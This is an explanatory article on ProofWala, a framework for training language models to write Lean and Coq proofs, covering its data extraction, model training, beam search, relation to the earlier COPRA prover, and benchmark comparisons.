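# ProofWala: training theorem provers on both Lean and Coq proofs

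## Proof assistants and what ProofWala set out to do

ProofWala is an open-source framework for training language models to write mathematical proofs in Lean and Coq. These are proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs. Most earlier tools of this kind worked with only one proof assistant. Amitayush Thakur, George Tsoukalas, Greg Durrett and Swarat Chaudhuri developed ProofWala at the University of Texas at Austin. *ProofWala* (Thakur et al., 2025) reported that a model trained on proofs in both languages proved more theorems than models trained on one. The team took this as evidence of transfer, meaning that training data from one proof assistant improves results in another.

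The framework has three parts. A library called itp-interface runs commands in either proof assistant and records what happens, a training module fits a model to those records, and a search module uses the model to look for new proofs. "ITP" stands for interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant. "Wala" is a suffix in Indic languages for someone associated with a particular thing.

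### Goals, tactics and proof states

A textbook proof leaves small gaps for the reader to fill. A proof assistant accepts none: people write definitions, theorems and proofs in its formal language, and the program checks every step. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a position paper that Chaudhuri co-wrote, name Coq, Isabelle and Lean as common examples. The three have different logical foundations but look much alike to a user. Recent efforts to formalize research mathematics mostly use Lean, whose main library, Mathlib, held 161,483 theorems in late 2024. Coq has a longer record in software verification, where the aim is to prove that a program does what its specification demands. (Coq now has a new name. Version 9.0, of 12 March 2025, completed the change to Rocq Prover (2025).)

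A proof in Lean or Coq usually works backwards from the theorem, which is the first goal. The user enters a command called a tactic, and the proof assistant either rejects it or replaces the goal with new ones that are ideally simpler. Some tactics close a goal without creating new ones. Each goal comes with hypotheses, the facts that the user may rely on to prove it. The open goals and their hypotheses make up the proof state. The theorem is proved when no goals remain.

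A small Lean example comes from PyPI's *itp-interface* page, which documents the library. Let p and q be any two propositions. The hypothesis hp gives us p, the hypothesis hq gives us q, and the theorem to prove is "p and q and p". Lean reads this as p ∧ (q ∧ p), where ∧ means "and". Five tactics do it:

| Tactic | Effect | Open goals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | { p ∧ (q ∧ p) } |
| `apply And.intro` | splits the "and" into its two halves | { p, q ∧ p } |
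| `exact hp` | closes p, which is what hp provides | { q ∧ p } |
| `apply And.intro` | splits the remaining "and" | { q, p } |
| `exact hq` | closes q | { p } |
| `exact hp` | closes p | { } |

The hypotheses don't change in this example, but other tactics can change them. For example, `intro` changes the goal "P implies Q" to Q and adds P as a hypothesis.

Thakur and colleagues turn this picture into a formal model. An obligation is a pair (g, h), where g is a goal and h the hypotheses available for it. A state O is a finite set of obligations. The initial state holds a single pair, taken from the theorem statement, and the empty set has the name QED. A transition function T(O, a) gives the state that results from applying tactic a in state O. Writing H for the two hypotheses of the example, its first step is

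T({(p ∧ (q ∧ p), H)}, `apply And.intro`) = {(p, H), (q ∧ p, H)}.

For a sequence of tactics, the function applies them one after another:

T_seq(O, ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩) = T(T_seq(O, ⟨a₁, …, aₙ₋₁⟩), aₙ).

A proof is then any sequence α for which T_seq(O_in, α) = QED, where O_in is the initial state.

The definition simplifies in two ways. First, if a tactic fails, T(O, a) is O. *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the group's earlier prover, COPRA, which had a separate error state for this case, with the proof assistant's error message attached. Without that state, a sequence containing a failed tactic could still count as a proof under the definition, although Lean would reject the script. Second, the definition uses sets of goals, which have no order and no duplicates. In the example, `exact hq` works because q happens to be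 the first goal in Lean's list, and the theorem p ∧ p would split into two identical goals that a set can hold only once. Neither simplification causes problems in practice, since the software catches failures and stores goals in lists. In exchange, the definition contains nothing specific to Lean or Coq, so one model can in principle learn from both and work in both.

### Learning tactics from existing proofs

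Most neural provers, including ProofWala, follow a method from Polu and Sutskever's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). Their prover, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a formal language with very simple rules. They split about 38,000 Metamath proofs into some three million steps and turned each step into a training text, with the goal first and then the step the existing proof takes at that point. The language model learned to produce the step when given the goal. In ProofWala's notation, such a model learns p(a | O), the probability of tactic a given state O.

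On its own this is a fairly weak prover, because one bad guess can spoil the whole sequence. The second half of the recipe is search. GPT-f samples 32 candidate steps for a goal, discards the ones that the checker rejects, and puts the new subgoals in a queue. Next it expands the goal that it reached by the most probable path, judged by the sum

log p(a₁ | O₀) + log p(a₂ | O₁) + …

and so on, for 128 expansions per attempt in the standard setting. Every further step lowers the sum, so the search tends to spread out over shallow goals before it goes deep. With larger settings for the final test, GPT-f proved 56.22 percent of the theorems that Polu and Sutskever had held out from training. The best earlier system had managed 21.16 percent.

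Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath partly because a Metamath goal, together with the list of theorems proved so far, contains everything a proof step depends on. Lean and Coq have imported files and user-defined tactics, which make them more convenient for people but make it harder to record what a step depends on. ProofWala has to solve this problem for both languages. Polu and Sutskever also found that their model did better after training on informal mathematics from the web. This matters for ProofWala because it was an early sign that training on material from outside a formal language can help a model write proofs in that language.

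Some later provers generate a whole proof at once instead of searching for one. In late 2024, Yang and colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of the two approaches.

These provers sample tactics at random, so one search may prove a theorem that another missed. They are therefore usually scored by pass-at-k, the share of theorems proved in at least one of k attempts. Each attempt is a whole search, which can involve thousands of calls to the model, so two provers with the same k may use very different amounts of computing. For COPRA, Thakur and colleagues changed the measure to also cap the number of model calls.

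There are two ways to arrive at the number. One is to run k attempts and count the theorems that fell. The other is to run a larger number n, see that c of them succeeded, and calculate how often k attempts drawn from the n would include a success:

pass-at-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recommend the second method, and the first ProofWala paper cites them for the measure. Its figures nevertheless look like plain counts. On the Lean test set of 991 theorems, the Lean-only model's scores run from 24.92 percent for one attempt to 28.25 percent for five. These correspond to 247, 264, 273, 278 and 280 theorems, and averages over random draws would rarely come out whole at every k. Four extra attempts brought this model 33 more theorems.

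### Separate tools and scarce proofs

By 2025 many groups were using the GPT-f recipe, but they had mostly built their tools for a single proof assistant. LeanDojo and the NTP Toolkit extract training data from Lean, while CoqGym and CoqPyt extract it from Coq. Thakur and colleagues complained that formats were isolated and that there was no open, language-independent platform for neural proof search. They argued that this made provers hard to compare and ruled out any potential gains from training on several languages together.

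A common platform removes only part of the first obstacle. As Yang and colleagues point out, the same theorem can be much harder to prove in one assistant than in another because their built-in automation differs. Even with identical search software, a score of 30 percent in Lean would therefore not be equivalent to 30 percent in Coq. ProofWala's main experiments avoid this problem by comparing different models on the same test set.

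The second obstacle is the shortage of data. Language models improve with more text, but there is not much formal proof available. Yang and colleagues cite the Proof Pile, a dataset that pooled proofs from six formal languages, including Lean and Coq, and totaled only 500 megabytes. The Python code on GitHub is larger by orders of magnitude. They discuss automatically translating informal mathematics into formal statements, automatically generating new problems and proofs, and making better use of existing data by combining languages. Combining languages looked attractive because the collections complement each other, with more software verification in Coq and more research mathematics in Lean. It also had a precedent in programming, where models trained on several languages often beat models trained on one with equivalent resources. Yang and colleagues saw "a promising opportunity" in a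 prover that would combine, for example, Lean, Coq and Isabelle.

Chaudhuri announced that position paper on Bluesky on 23 December 2024 and contrasted its approach with that of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which relied on language models and large-scale search when answering. Chaudhuri and the other authors wanted proof assistants to help create good synthetic data and give rigorous feedback on each attempt. ProofWala followed less than two months later and applied the multilingual idea to two of the three languages. Its training data come from proofs that people had already written, which the software replays step by step, even though the paper's title includes the words "data synthesis".

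### Two papers, two emphases

The first version of *ProofWala*, by Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, is dated 7 February 2025. Its abstract is mainly about transfer between proof assistants. It starts with the opportunities that single-assistant models miss and leads up to the result that the multilingual model "outperforms Lean-only and Coq-only models". The same claim appears in nearly the same words in a listing on the website of ICML, a large machine learning conference.

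Later in the 2025 paper, Thakur and colleagues are more guarded. They tested whether the gaps between the models could easily be due to chance, and called the results inconclusive on three of the five test sets. They still thought it reasonable to conclude that the multilingual model "generally outperforms" the other two.

The public announcements began with the software. Thakur (2025) presented the work on 10 February in *itp-interface and proof-wala*, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat forum. Most of the message lists practical advantages: code that works for both assistants, parallel execution of tactics, and fixes for known faults in the existing Lean interface, including one that let incorrect proofs through. The message mentions the multilingual models and "consistent performance improvements" near the end. The archived thread, last updated in December 2025, contains no replies.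 On 22 February, Chaudhuri began a Bluesky thread by crediting Thakur with a new framework for machine-learning-aided theorem proving that allows multilingual training and data collection from both Coq and Lean.

The revised *ProofWala* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), written for ITP 2026, a conference on interactive theorem proving, moved in the same direction. Its abstract opens with the need for robust infrastructure, and transfer is now the last of three contributions, after the engineering library and the parallel proof search. In the conclusion, Thakur and colleagues call the primary contribution "architectural". They claim statistical significance only for the Lean test set, which is the largest, and for an experiment in which they trained the models further on a Coq library of category theory. Elsewhere they describe trends in favour of multilingual training.

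The main pass-at-k scores and significance values are identical in the two papers, so new results cannot explain the narrower claim. The software did change, mainly because the group rebuilt the part that communicates with Lean, and the 2026 paper adds some experiments. The venue may also have played a role, since people at a conference on proof assistants care about tools. The 2026 wording fits the evidence better, and it would have fitted just as well in 2025.

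In 2025 Thakur and colleagues wrote that the multilingual model outperformed Proverbot9001, an earlier neural prover for Coq, on theorems from CompCert, a project that verifies a compiler. That claim later disappeared from the discussion of the main results. The COPRA paper reports that Proverbot9001 proved 98 of the 501 test theorems. Based on its reported percentages, the multilingual model proved 90 with one attempt, 99 with two and 110 with five, so whether it did better depends on the number of attempts allowed.

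## Turning Lean and Coq proofs into data and a trained model

ProofWala's training data come from public repositories of Lean and Coq proofs. The user first compiles a repository in its proof assistant. Then itp-interface goes through the theorems and replays each human-written proof one tactic at a time, saving the proof state before and after every tactic. A proof with tactics a₁, …, aₙ gives n proof steps,

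(O₀, a₁, O₁), (O₁, a₂, O₂), …, (Oₙ₋₁, aₙ, QED),

where O₀ is the state that the theorem statement sets up. The software also notes which lemmas each tactic refers to.

The "data synthesis" in the title refers to this extraction, not to inventing new theorems. The software adds the proof states, which a proof script doesn't contain. A Coq file might contain the line `intros n.`, but a reader has to run Coq to see which goal that line acted on.

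### One format for two languages

Thakur and colleagues illustrate the format with the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The 2026 *ProofWala* paper gives the first proof step in both languages:

| Field | Coq | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem_name` | `nat_plus_0_is_n` | `nat_plus_0_is_n` |
| `start_goals`, hypotheses | none | none |
| `start_goals`, goal | `forall n : nat, n + 0 = n` | `∀ (n : Nat), Nat.add n 0 = n` |
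| `proof_steps` | `intros n.` | `intro n` |
| `end_goals`, hypotheses | `n : nat` | `n : Nat` |
| `end_goals`, goal | `n + 0 = n` | `Nat.add n 0 = n` |

In both cases the tactic adds an arbitrary number n to the hypotheses. The fields are the same, but the software leaves each goal and tactic in its original language, including the full stop that ends a Coq command.

The two proofs diverge right after this step. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 simplifies to n and the tactic `rfl` ("both sides are the same") finishes the proof. Coq defines it by recursion on the first number, so the Coq proof needs induction. A model trained on both languages therefore has to learn what they share and where two nearly identical states need different tactics.

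The model doesn't get to see the whole record. Its prompt starts with the line "Goals to prove:" and then lists the numbered goals, each with its hypotheses if it has any. The reply is a single tactic. Short text markers separate the parts. Without those markers, the record above turns into this training example:

| | Coq | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Goals to prove: (1) `forall n : nat, n + 0 = n` | Goals to prove: (1) `∀ (n : Nat), Nat.add n 0 = n` |
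| Reply to learn | `intros n.` | `intro n` |

The layout follows COPRA's but leaves out the error messages. The PyPI page for *ProofWala* shows the finished multilingual model's output for a similar Coq goal, `forall n : nat, n + 1 = 1 + n`. The model outputs `induction n; trivial.`, which starts an induction and then tries to close the resulting goals with a simple tactic.

The prompt leaves out the state after the tactic, since that would reveal part of the answer. It also omits the theorem's name, source file and project, although the dataset's Hugging Face page lists these in the released records. Nor does it include a list of available lemmas. In one Lean example from the 2025 *ProofWala* paper, the target output is `simp [segment_eq_image']`, which tells Lean to simplify the goal using the named lemma. The model has to produce the lemma's exact name from what it learned in training.

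ProofWala deliberately leaves the name of the proof assistant out of its prompts, so the model has to choose a tactic from the goal and hypotheses alone. This makes what it learns from a Coq goal more likely to carry over to a Lean goal that looks similar. If every prompt began with a label such as "Lean", the model could learn to treat the two languages as separate tasks.

Leaving the language label out of the prompt only partly hides the language. Spellings such as `nat` and `Nat` usually reveal it, and the model has to recognize it anyway to write a valid tactic. Thakur and colleagues don't report a comparison with labelled prompts, so it's unclear how much omitting the label contributes.

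### Running tactics in Coq and Lean

To produce these records, itp-interface has to send tactics to each proof assistant and read back the results. For Coq it uses coq_serapy, a Python library from the developers of Proverbot9001. The supported versions are 8.10 through 8.18. (Both papers also give the range as "10.0 to 18.0", apparently without the leading 8.) The 2026 paper uses the name Rocq, but all the versions it lists predate the name change.

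The Lean side has changed more. In 2025 it ran on the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), a community tool that takes a command or tactic from another program and returns the result. The REPL had two faults that matter for large-scale proof search. It kept copies of proof states so that users could backtrack, and these could fill memory. It also sometimes accepted incomplete or wrong proofs.

The second fault was a missing check. Lean relies on its kernel, a small program that checks finished proofs, to guarantee correctness. Morrison (2025), in *request for help on the REPL*, explained that proofs sent to the REPL one tactic at a time never reached the kernel. In the same discussion, Matěj Kripner posted several "proofs" of 1 = 0 that the REPL had accepted, including one that cited the theorem it was supposed to prove. Auguste Poiroux wrote a repair, but it rejected many valid proofs and needed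 a follow-up. Morrison merged both in April 2025.

The ProofWala group already had its own fix in February, when Thakur announced the software. The main Lean scores come from the first paper, so they depend on that fix, which the paper mentions but doesn't explain. If the fix missed some false proofs, they could have raised the scores of both the Lean-only and the multilingual model. This would distort the comparison between the two only if it raised one model's scores more than the other's.

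For the 2026 version, Thakur and colleagues replaced the REPL with code that runs inside Lean's elaborator. People write Lean in a convenient notation that leaves a lot unsaid, and the elaborator turns it into the much simpler and fully explicit language that the kernel can check. It also runs the tactics. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* adds that the elaborator keeps a side table with information for interactive use, including the proof state at each point. Code inside the elaborator can therefore get at the states directly. (The 2026 paper says that the software replays proofs inside the "kernel", but in Lean the kernel only checks what the elaborator produces.)

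One benefit of the new code is better handling of nested proofs. In Lean, `have` lets a user state and prove an intermediate claim inside a larger proof. The code is meant to record the steps of both proofs correctly.

The larger gain is information about the project as a whole. Thakur and colleagues say that the REPL suits work on one file at a time and gives little access to a project's structure. The new version extracts a project's declarations (its definitions, theorems and other named items) and records which ones depend on which. It stores the resulting dependency graph for the entire repository in a database that users can search, for example to find the declarations that others rely on most. According to the documentation on PyPI, analyzing a file that imports Mathlib can use several gigabytes of memory, and by default the software stops the process when it reaches 30 percent of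 the machine's memory.

None of this affected the models in the experiments. Hugging Face lists 9 February 2025 as the last update to all three main models, and the dataset counts are the same in both papers. The dependency graphs could help future provers, for instance by suggesting relevant lemmas, but the current prompt doesn't use them.

The project and itp-interface have to use the same Lean version. The 2026 paper lists versions 4.15.0 through 4.24.0, and a May 2026 update extended the range to 4.30.0. Later versions may work if Lean's developers haven't changed anything that the code relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes a newer release, dated 14 September. It reports that AI-based testing had found three soundness issues in the kernel, now fixed, which are faults that could allow a proof of something false.

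Isabelle support is still preliminary, and the training set so far contains no Isabelle proofs. Isabelle processes a proof as part of a structured document, whereas itp-interface is designed to run tactics one by one. The group connected the two through PISA, an existing server for controlling Isabelle from other programs. Each running copy of PISA needs a full Isabelle installation and a saved memory image, which together take up tens of gigabytes. This quickly becomes impractical for ProofWala's search, which runs many copies of the proof assistant at once. Thakur and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem rather than a conceptual one. That seems fair, and collecting training data should be easier than searching, since it can run slowly on a few copies.

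### How it compares with other extraction tools

Much of this overlaps with existing tools. LeanDojo also lets a program interact with Lean. It began with Lean 3 and now supports Lean 4. It had the kernel check that the REPL lacked, but Poiroux noted in April 2025 that it didn't work with Lean 4.12.0 or later. CoqGym, its counterpart for Coq, only works up to Coq 8.12.0 because it depends on an older library.

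Pantograph is the closest competitor to itp-interface for Lean. It runs tactics in Lean 4, extracts proof data and can replay proofs. According to Thakur and colleagues, it doesn't build dependency graphs for whole projects and focuses on controlling a single copy of Lean. They compare the tools by features and don't measure whether itp-interface extracts data faster or more accurately than the others.

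The shared format is the most important difference for studying transfer. Researchers could have combined LeanDojo's data with CoqGym's, but they would first have had to convert both to a common format, and the model could have used any remaining differences in layout to identify the language.

### What is in the dataset

The training set has 442,607 proof steps from 76,997 theorems, or about 270 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). It draws on CompCert, the compiler verification project; MathComp, which covers mainly algebra; GeoCoq, which covers geometry; and Mathlib, Lean's general mathematics library. The last column below is the average number of proof steps per training theorem.

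| Source | Language | Training theorems | Training steps | Tokens | Test theorems | Steps per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Coq | 5,440 | 80,288 | 61.6 million | 501 | 14.8 |
| MathComp | Coq | 11,381 | 34,196 | 18.2 million | 536 | 3.0 |
| GeoCoq | Coq | 4,036 | 91,120 | 91.2 million | 505 | 22.6 |
| Mathlib | Lean | 56,140 | 237,003 | 99 million | 991 | 4.2 |
| Total | | 76,997 | 442,607 | 270 million | 2,533 | 5.7 |

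ProofWala leaves a fifth source, the Coq library CategoryTheory, out of this training set and saves it for a later fine-tuning experiment. The library has 573 training theorems, with 4,114 steps in total, and 101 test theorems.

A typical GeoCoq proof is more than five times as long as one from Mathlib, and some exceed 100 tactics. This makes GeoCoq hard for a step-by-step prover, which has to find a whole chain of tactics that work. But the number of steps also depends on writing style. MathComp authors often pack several operations into one line, so three steps there can do as much as a dozen elsewhere. The Coq data consist of three quite different collections, so even a Coq-only model has to handle a variety of subjects and styles.

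Lean supplies 73 percent of the theorems, 54 percent of the steps, and 37 percent of the tokens. Steps matter most here because each one is a training example, and by that measure the two languages are close to even. The data are public. The Coq training files, which Thakur posted in *ProofWalaDataset* under the username amitayusht, end at record 205,604, exactly the total for the three Coq sources.

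ProofWala reuses existing data splits where possible, taking the CompCert split from Proverbot9001 and the Mathlib split from LeanDojo. For MathComp and GeoCoq, it randomly assigns theorems to training, validation and test sets, with at least 500 for testing. LeanDojo's Mathlib test set has 2,000 theorems, but only 991 have tactic proofs in the dataset. Lean users can also write a proof directly as an expression, which leaves no tactics to record. The Lean scores therefore apply only to theorems that people chose to prove with tactics.

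The Mathlib split is also random, so the training set can contain theorems closely related to a test theorem, perhaps from the same file. This makes the test easier than one on a new project, though it helps the Lean-only and multilingual models alike.

### Three models with equal training

Thakur and colleagues started from CodeT5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters already trained on large amounts of program code. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) to make three models, one using the Lean data, one using the Coq data and one using both. The training took about three days on a cluster of 16 Nvidia GH200 nodes.

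The group wanted to train several models on comparable budgets and wasn't aiming for record scores, so it chose CodeT5-Base, which is very small by current standards. The group expects transfer to persist in larger models and perhaps grow stronger, but hasn't tested this. A larger model might instead gain less, because it may have learned a lot about both languages before fine-tuning.

All three models received 34,000 updates, small adjustments to the model's parameters, with a batch size of 128 examples per update. If 128 is the total across all processors, each model saw

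34,000 × 128 = 4,352,000

examples, counting repeats. Dividing by the size of each dataset gives the number of passes:

| Model | Distinct steps | Passes over the data | Lean examples seen | Coq examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-only | 237,003 | 18.4 | 4.35 million | 0 |
| Coq-only | 205,604 | 21.2 | 0 | 4.35 million |
| Multilingual | 442,607 | 9.8 | 2.33 million | 2.02 million |

The papers don't specify whether 128 is the total or the number per processor. If it is per processor, every model would have made many more passes, but the ratios between the models would be the same.

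The group kept the number of updates equal so that the multilingual model couldn't do better just by training for longer. If every model had made ten passes over its own data, the multilingual one would have received roughly twice as many updates as either of the others. Thakur and colleagues took this approach from earlier work by Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik, who had trained models to translate informal mathematics into two formal languages.

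The control is sensible, but it can bias the comparison in either direction. The multilingual model gets only about half as much training in each language. If the models were still improving when training ended, this puts the multilingual model at a disadvantage, and better results despite that would be stronger evidence of transfer.

The opposite problem is overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse at new ones. The single-language models are at greater risk because they see the same examples about twice as often. If they overfit, the multilingual model could do better because its data was more varied and repeated less, even if it learned nothing useful about Lean from Coq proofs.

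A Lean-only model trained for about 18,200 updates would help distinguish these explanations, since it would train on each Lean step as often as the multilingual model does. If it scored lower than the Lean-only model with 34,000 updates, overfitting would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. The group may already have a similar model, because its settings include a checkpoint, or saved copy, at 20,000 updates, when the Lean-only model had made about 10.8 passes through its data. This checkpoint isn't a perfect match, since the size of the adjustments shrinks during training and was still fairly large at that point. Testing it would take little compute, but neither paper reports the result.

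## How ProofWala searches for proofs, and its relation to COPRA

ProofWala's search module supports best-first search, the method in the GPT-f recipe, but the experiments use beam search. Beam search builds all candidate proofs one tactic at a time and keeps only a limited number of states at each depth.

### One round of beam search

The search begins with one open state, which contains just the theorem. According to the pseudocode in *ProofWala*, each round then works like this:

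1. The model samples 32 tactics for every open state.
2. The software runs the tactics in Lean or Coq and discards any that fail.
3. If one of the new states is QED, the search stops with a proof.
4. Otherwise the 32 best new states become the open states for the next round.

An attempt fails if time runs out or if no tactic works in any open state. The time limit is 600 seconds, or 1,200 for GeoCoq because its proofs are long. A 100-tactic proof takes 100 rounds, so even the longer limit allows only 12 seconds per round.

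A setting called temperature controls how random the samples are. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. ProofWala uses T = 0.75, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.86 and 0.14.

The ranking in step 4 uses negative log-likelihood. If a tactic a consists of tokens t₁, …, tₘ, its score in state O is

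NLL(a | O) = −[log p(t₁ | O) + log p(t₂ | O, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | O, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)].

This equals −log p(a | O), so likely tactics have low scores. A tactic with probability 0.36 scores about 1.0, and one with probability 0.01 scores about 4.6. The search keeps the states with the lowest scores.

The pseudocode suggests that ProofWala scores a state by only the last tactic that led to it, whereas GPT-f adds up the scores along the whole path. With ProofWala's score, a doubtful early step stops counting against a state as soon as a likely tactic follows it. Both scores reflect how well tactics match the human proofs in the training data, not how much of the proof is left. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a Lean prover that also learns to predict how much is left and uses this to guide the search.

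NanoProof can also split a state into separate goals and work on each independently, for example the base case and the inductive step of an induction. ProofWala needs a single sequence of tactics that closes all the goals in a state, so it may have to solve the same goal in several branches.

Beam search can also miss a proof because it never returns to a state it has dropped. This is probably rare with a limit of 32, since the search trees the group analyzed averaged fewer than 20 states even on GeoCoq.

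### Running tactics in parallel

With 32 open states and 32 tactics for each, a round can involve up to 1,024 tactics. A running copy of Lean or Coq is normally in one proof state at a time, and a successful tactic moves it to another. With a single copy, the software would have to return to the earlier state before running the next tactic.

ProofWala avoids this with an environment pool, a set of running copies whose current states it tracks. For each open state, the software runs different tactics at the same time on the copies already in that state, then records each copy's resulting state. If no copy is in the right state, it creates new ones. LeanDojo and Pantograph, by contrast, run the tactics for a theorem one after another. Ray, a framework for distributed computing, can spread ProofWala's copies across several machines. The example command on PyPI's *ProofWala* page sets up a Ray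 cluster with 20 processors.

The group tested the effect of parallelism on miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition mathematics with 244 problems in its test set. The results are for the multilingual model:

| Processors | Pass-at-5 | Problems proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.54% | 55 | 83.32 seconds |
| 20 | 26.23% | 64 | 74.56 seconds |

The search proved nine more problems with the same model when it ran on more processors. The 2026 *ProofWala* paper attributes the gain to trying more tactics per state and pruning bad branches earlier. But the beam width fixes how many tactics the model samples for each state, so much of the gain probably comes from completing more rounds before the time limit.

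Using two and a half times as many processors saves only about 11 percent of the time. Running tactics is only part of the work, since the model also has to generate them. The test shows that ProofWala's scores depend on the hardware, so a fair comparison between two models needs the same number of processors as well as the same time limit. It covers only two settings, which is too few to show where the gains level off.

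### COPRA, the group's earlier prover

COPRA, short for "In-context Prover Agent", also works in both Lean and Coq. Thakur, Tsoukalas, Yeming Wen, Jimmy Xin and Chaudhuri created it, and it appeared in 2023 and at a conference in 2024. It used GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, without further training on proofs.

COPRA searches depth-first, following one line of proof as far as it can before trying another. At each state, it prompts GPT-4 for a single tactic and runs it. If the tactic works, COPRA moves on to the new state. If it fails, COPRA adds it to a list of bad tactics for that state and prompts GPT-4 again with the error message included. After a fixed number of tries, it backtracks to the previous state.

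Some tactics run without error but don't help, such as rewriting a + b as b + a and then back again. COPRA catches many of these by rejecting any new state that is at least as hard as one already on the current path. It treats state A as at least as hard as state B if every goal in B also appears in A with the same hypotheses or fewer.

Thakur and colleagues illustrate the process with a simple theorem: if x is even, then so is x². In Lean, `x % 2` is the remainder when x is divided by 2. After an initial `intro h`, the hypothesis h is `x % 2 = 0`. The search then makes these four queries:

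| Query | Current goal | Tactic from GPT-4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(x * x) % 2 = 0` | `rw h` | Error: `x % 2` doesn't occur in the goal |
| 2 | `(x * x) % 2 = 0` | `apply nat.mul_mod_right` | Error: the lemma doesn't fit the goal |
| 3 | `(x * x) % 2 = 0` | `rw nat.mul_mod` | The goal becomes `((x % 2) * (x % 2)) % 2 = 0` |
| 4 | `((x % 2) * (x % 2)) % 2 = 0` | `rw h` | Both copies of `x % 2` become 0 |

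The tactic `rw h` replaces `x % 2` with 0. It fails at first because the goal contains the remainder of x * x, not of x. The third query's tactic applies a lemma that brings `x % 2` into the goal. Then `rw h` works, and two more tactics finish the proof. COPRA keeps a separate list of bad tactics for each state because a tactic that fails in one state may be the right choice in the next. GPT-4 got this theorem wrong when it had to write the whole proof in one go.

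On miniF2F, COPRA proved 26.63 percent of the problems with up to 60 queries each. It proved 24.59 percent without backtracking, so most of its successes didn't depend on it. GPT-4 alone proved 13.52 percent with one whole-proof attempt, and 15.98 percent with as many attempts as COPRA had used queries. The feedback from Lean made a large difference.

COPRA improved further when its prompt included relevant lemmas retrieved from Lean's mathematical library, and when it had an informal proof that GPT-4 wrote in advance as a guide. With both additions, plus 100 queries and twice the time, COPRA proved 75 problems, or 30.74 percent.

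GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training, since Lean proofs of 80 of the problems were publicly available. Thakur and colleagues compared these with COPRA's 75 proofs and found 22 exact matches, 17 of which used only a single standard tactic. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though they couldn't rule it out.

In Coq, COPRA with retrieval proved 57 of 118 CompCert theorems. To save money, the group tested it on all 98 theorems that Proverbot9001 could prove and only 20 others, chosen at random, so the result isn't a success rate for CompCert as a whole. COPRA did slightly better than Proverbot9001 when both had the same number of queries, but Proverbot9001 proved far more of these theorems with its full budget.

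### What ProofWala kept and what it changed

ProofWala kept COPRA's formal model and its prompt format, without the error messages, and replaced GPT-4 with a much smaller model trained on existing proofs. It also added data extraction, model training and parallel search for a single theorem.

COPRA uses GPT-4, which can read an error message and change its approach, but the group found that each query took about 13 seconds. ProofWala's model can't learn from a failed tactic during a search, so the software samples many tactics and uses the proof assistant to check which ones work.

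The COPRA experiments had already included a prover of this second kind, ReProver, which is a small model trained on Lean proofs. ReProver needed an average of 123 queries for each miniF2F problem it solved, while the basic version of COPRA needed about four. Each ReProver query took only half a second, but ReProver still spent more time per successful proof than COPRA.

In the COPRA paper, the group suggested that a smaller model might do better if it trained on interactions with the proof assistant, and proposed using COPRA's own searches to generate the data. ProofWala carries out part of this idea, but its training data come from finished human proofs, which contain no failed attempts, so the model sees no examples of recovering from an error. The group has suggested using ProofWala's search trees as training data in future. This would add machine-made proofs, but the trees also leave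 out tactics that cause errors.

COPRA is still in development and now shares software with ProofWala. The setup instructions on its PyPI page include installing itp-interface. The current package can work on several theorems at once, whereas ProofWala's pool speeds up the search for one proof. COPRA's reported pass-at-5 on miniF2F is about 42.8 percent using GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without retrieval. The exact figure corresponds to 104 of 243 problems, so the run probably left one out.

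This is well above ProofWala's 26.23 percent, but GPT-OSS-20b has roughly 90 times as many parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from COPRA's use of feedback. Running COPRA's search on the same model with and without error messages would help separate the two.

### How strong is ProofWala?

The 2025 paper's claim that its multilingual model beats Proverbot9001 on CompCert holds only if the model gets more than one attempt. The Coq-only model, trained without any Lean data, also proved fewer theorems than Proverbot9001 with one attempt (88 against 98) and more with five (104). Even a win with one attempt would have been weak evidence for transfer. The two provers also had different budgets, since Proverbot9001 doesn't stop at a time limit.

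Provers with much higher miniF2F scores existed well before the 2026 paper. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists published results by date. The best is from Seed-Prover, which solved 243 of the 244 problems in July 2025. The benchmark is now of little use for distinguishing the strongest systems.

| Prover | What the model writes | Search budget | Lean version | miniF2F |
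|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWala, multilingual | one tactic | 5 attempts of up to 600 seconds | 4 | 26.23% |
| COPRA with GPT-4 Turbo | one tactic | 1 attempt, 100 queries | 3 | 30.74% |
| COPRA with GPT-OSS-20b | one tactic | 5 attempts | 4.21 | 42.8% |
| NanoProof | one tactic | 16 attempts of 512 search steps | 4.27 | 50.8% |
| Seed-Prover | whole proofs | no fixed total | 4 | 99.6% |

These scores are only a rough guide to relative strength. Jiang and colleagues warn that Lean versions, problem formulations and search budgets differ, and that many budgets can't be converted into a common unit. But those differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between ProofWala and Seed-Prover.

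The 2026 *ProofWala* paper responds that the group used miniF2F to test how well the models handled problems unlike their training data, not to get the best score. This defense is reasonable, since a low score doesn't invalidate a comparison between two otherwise identical models.

Kripner and Straka report that BFS-Prover-V2, which also searches tactic by tactic, reached 86.1 percent with a 32-billion-parameter model and 95.1 percent with a separate planning model, so the low score doesn't show that this kind of search is ineffective. They consider it an open question whether small models with classical search can compete with large language models given the same amount of computing.

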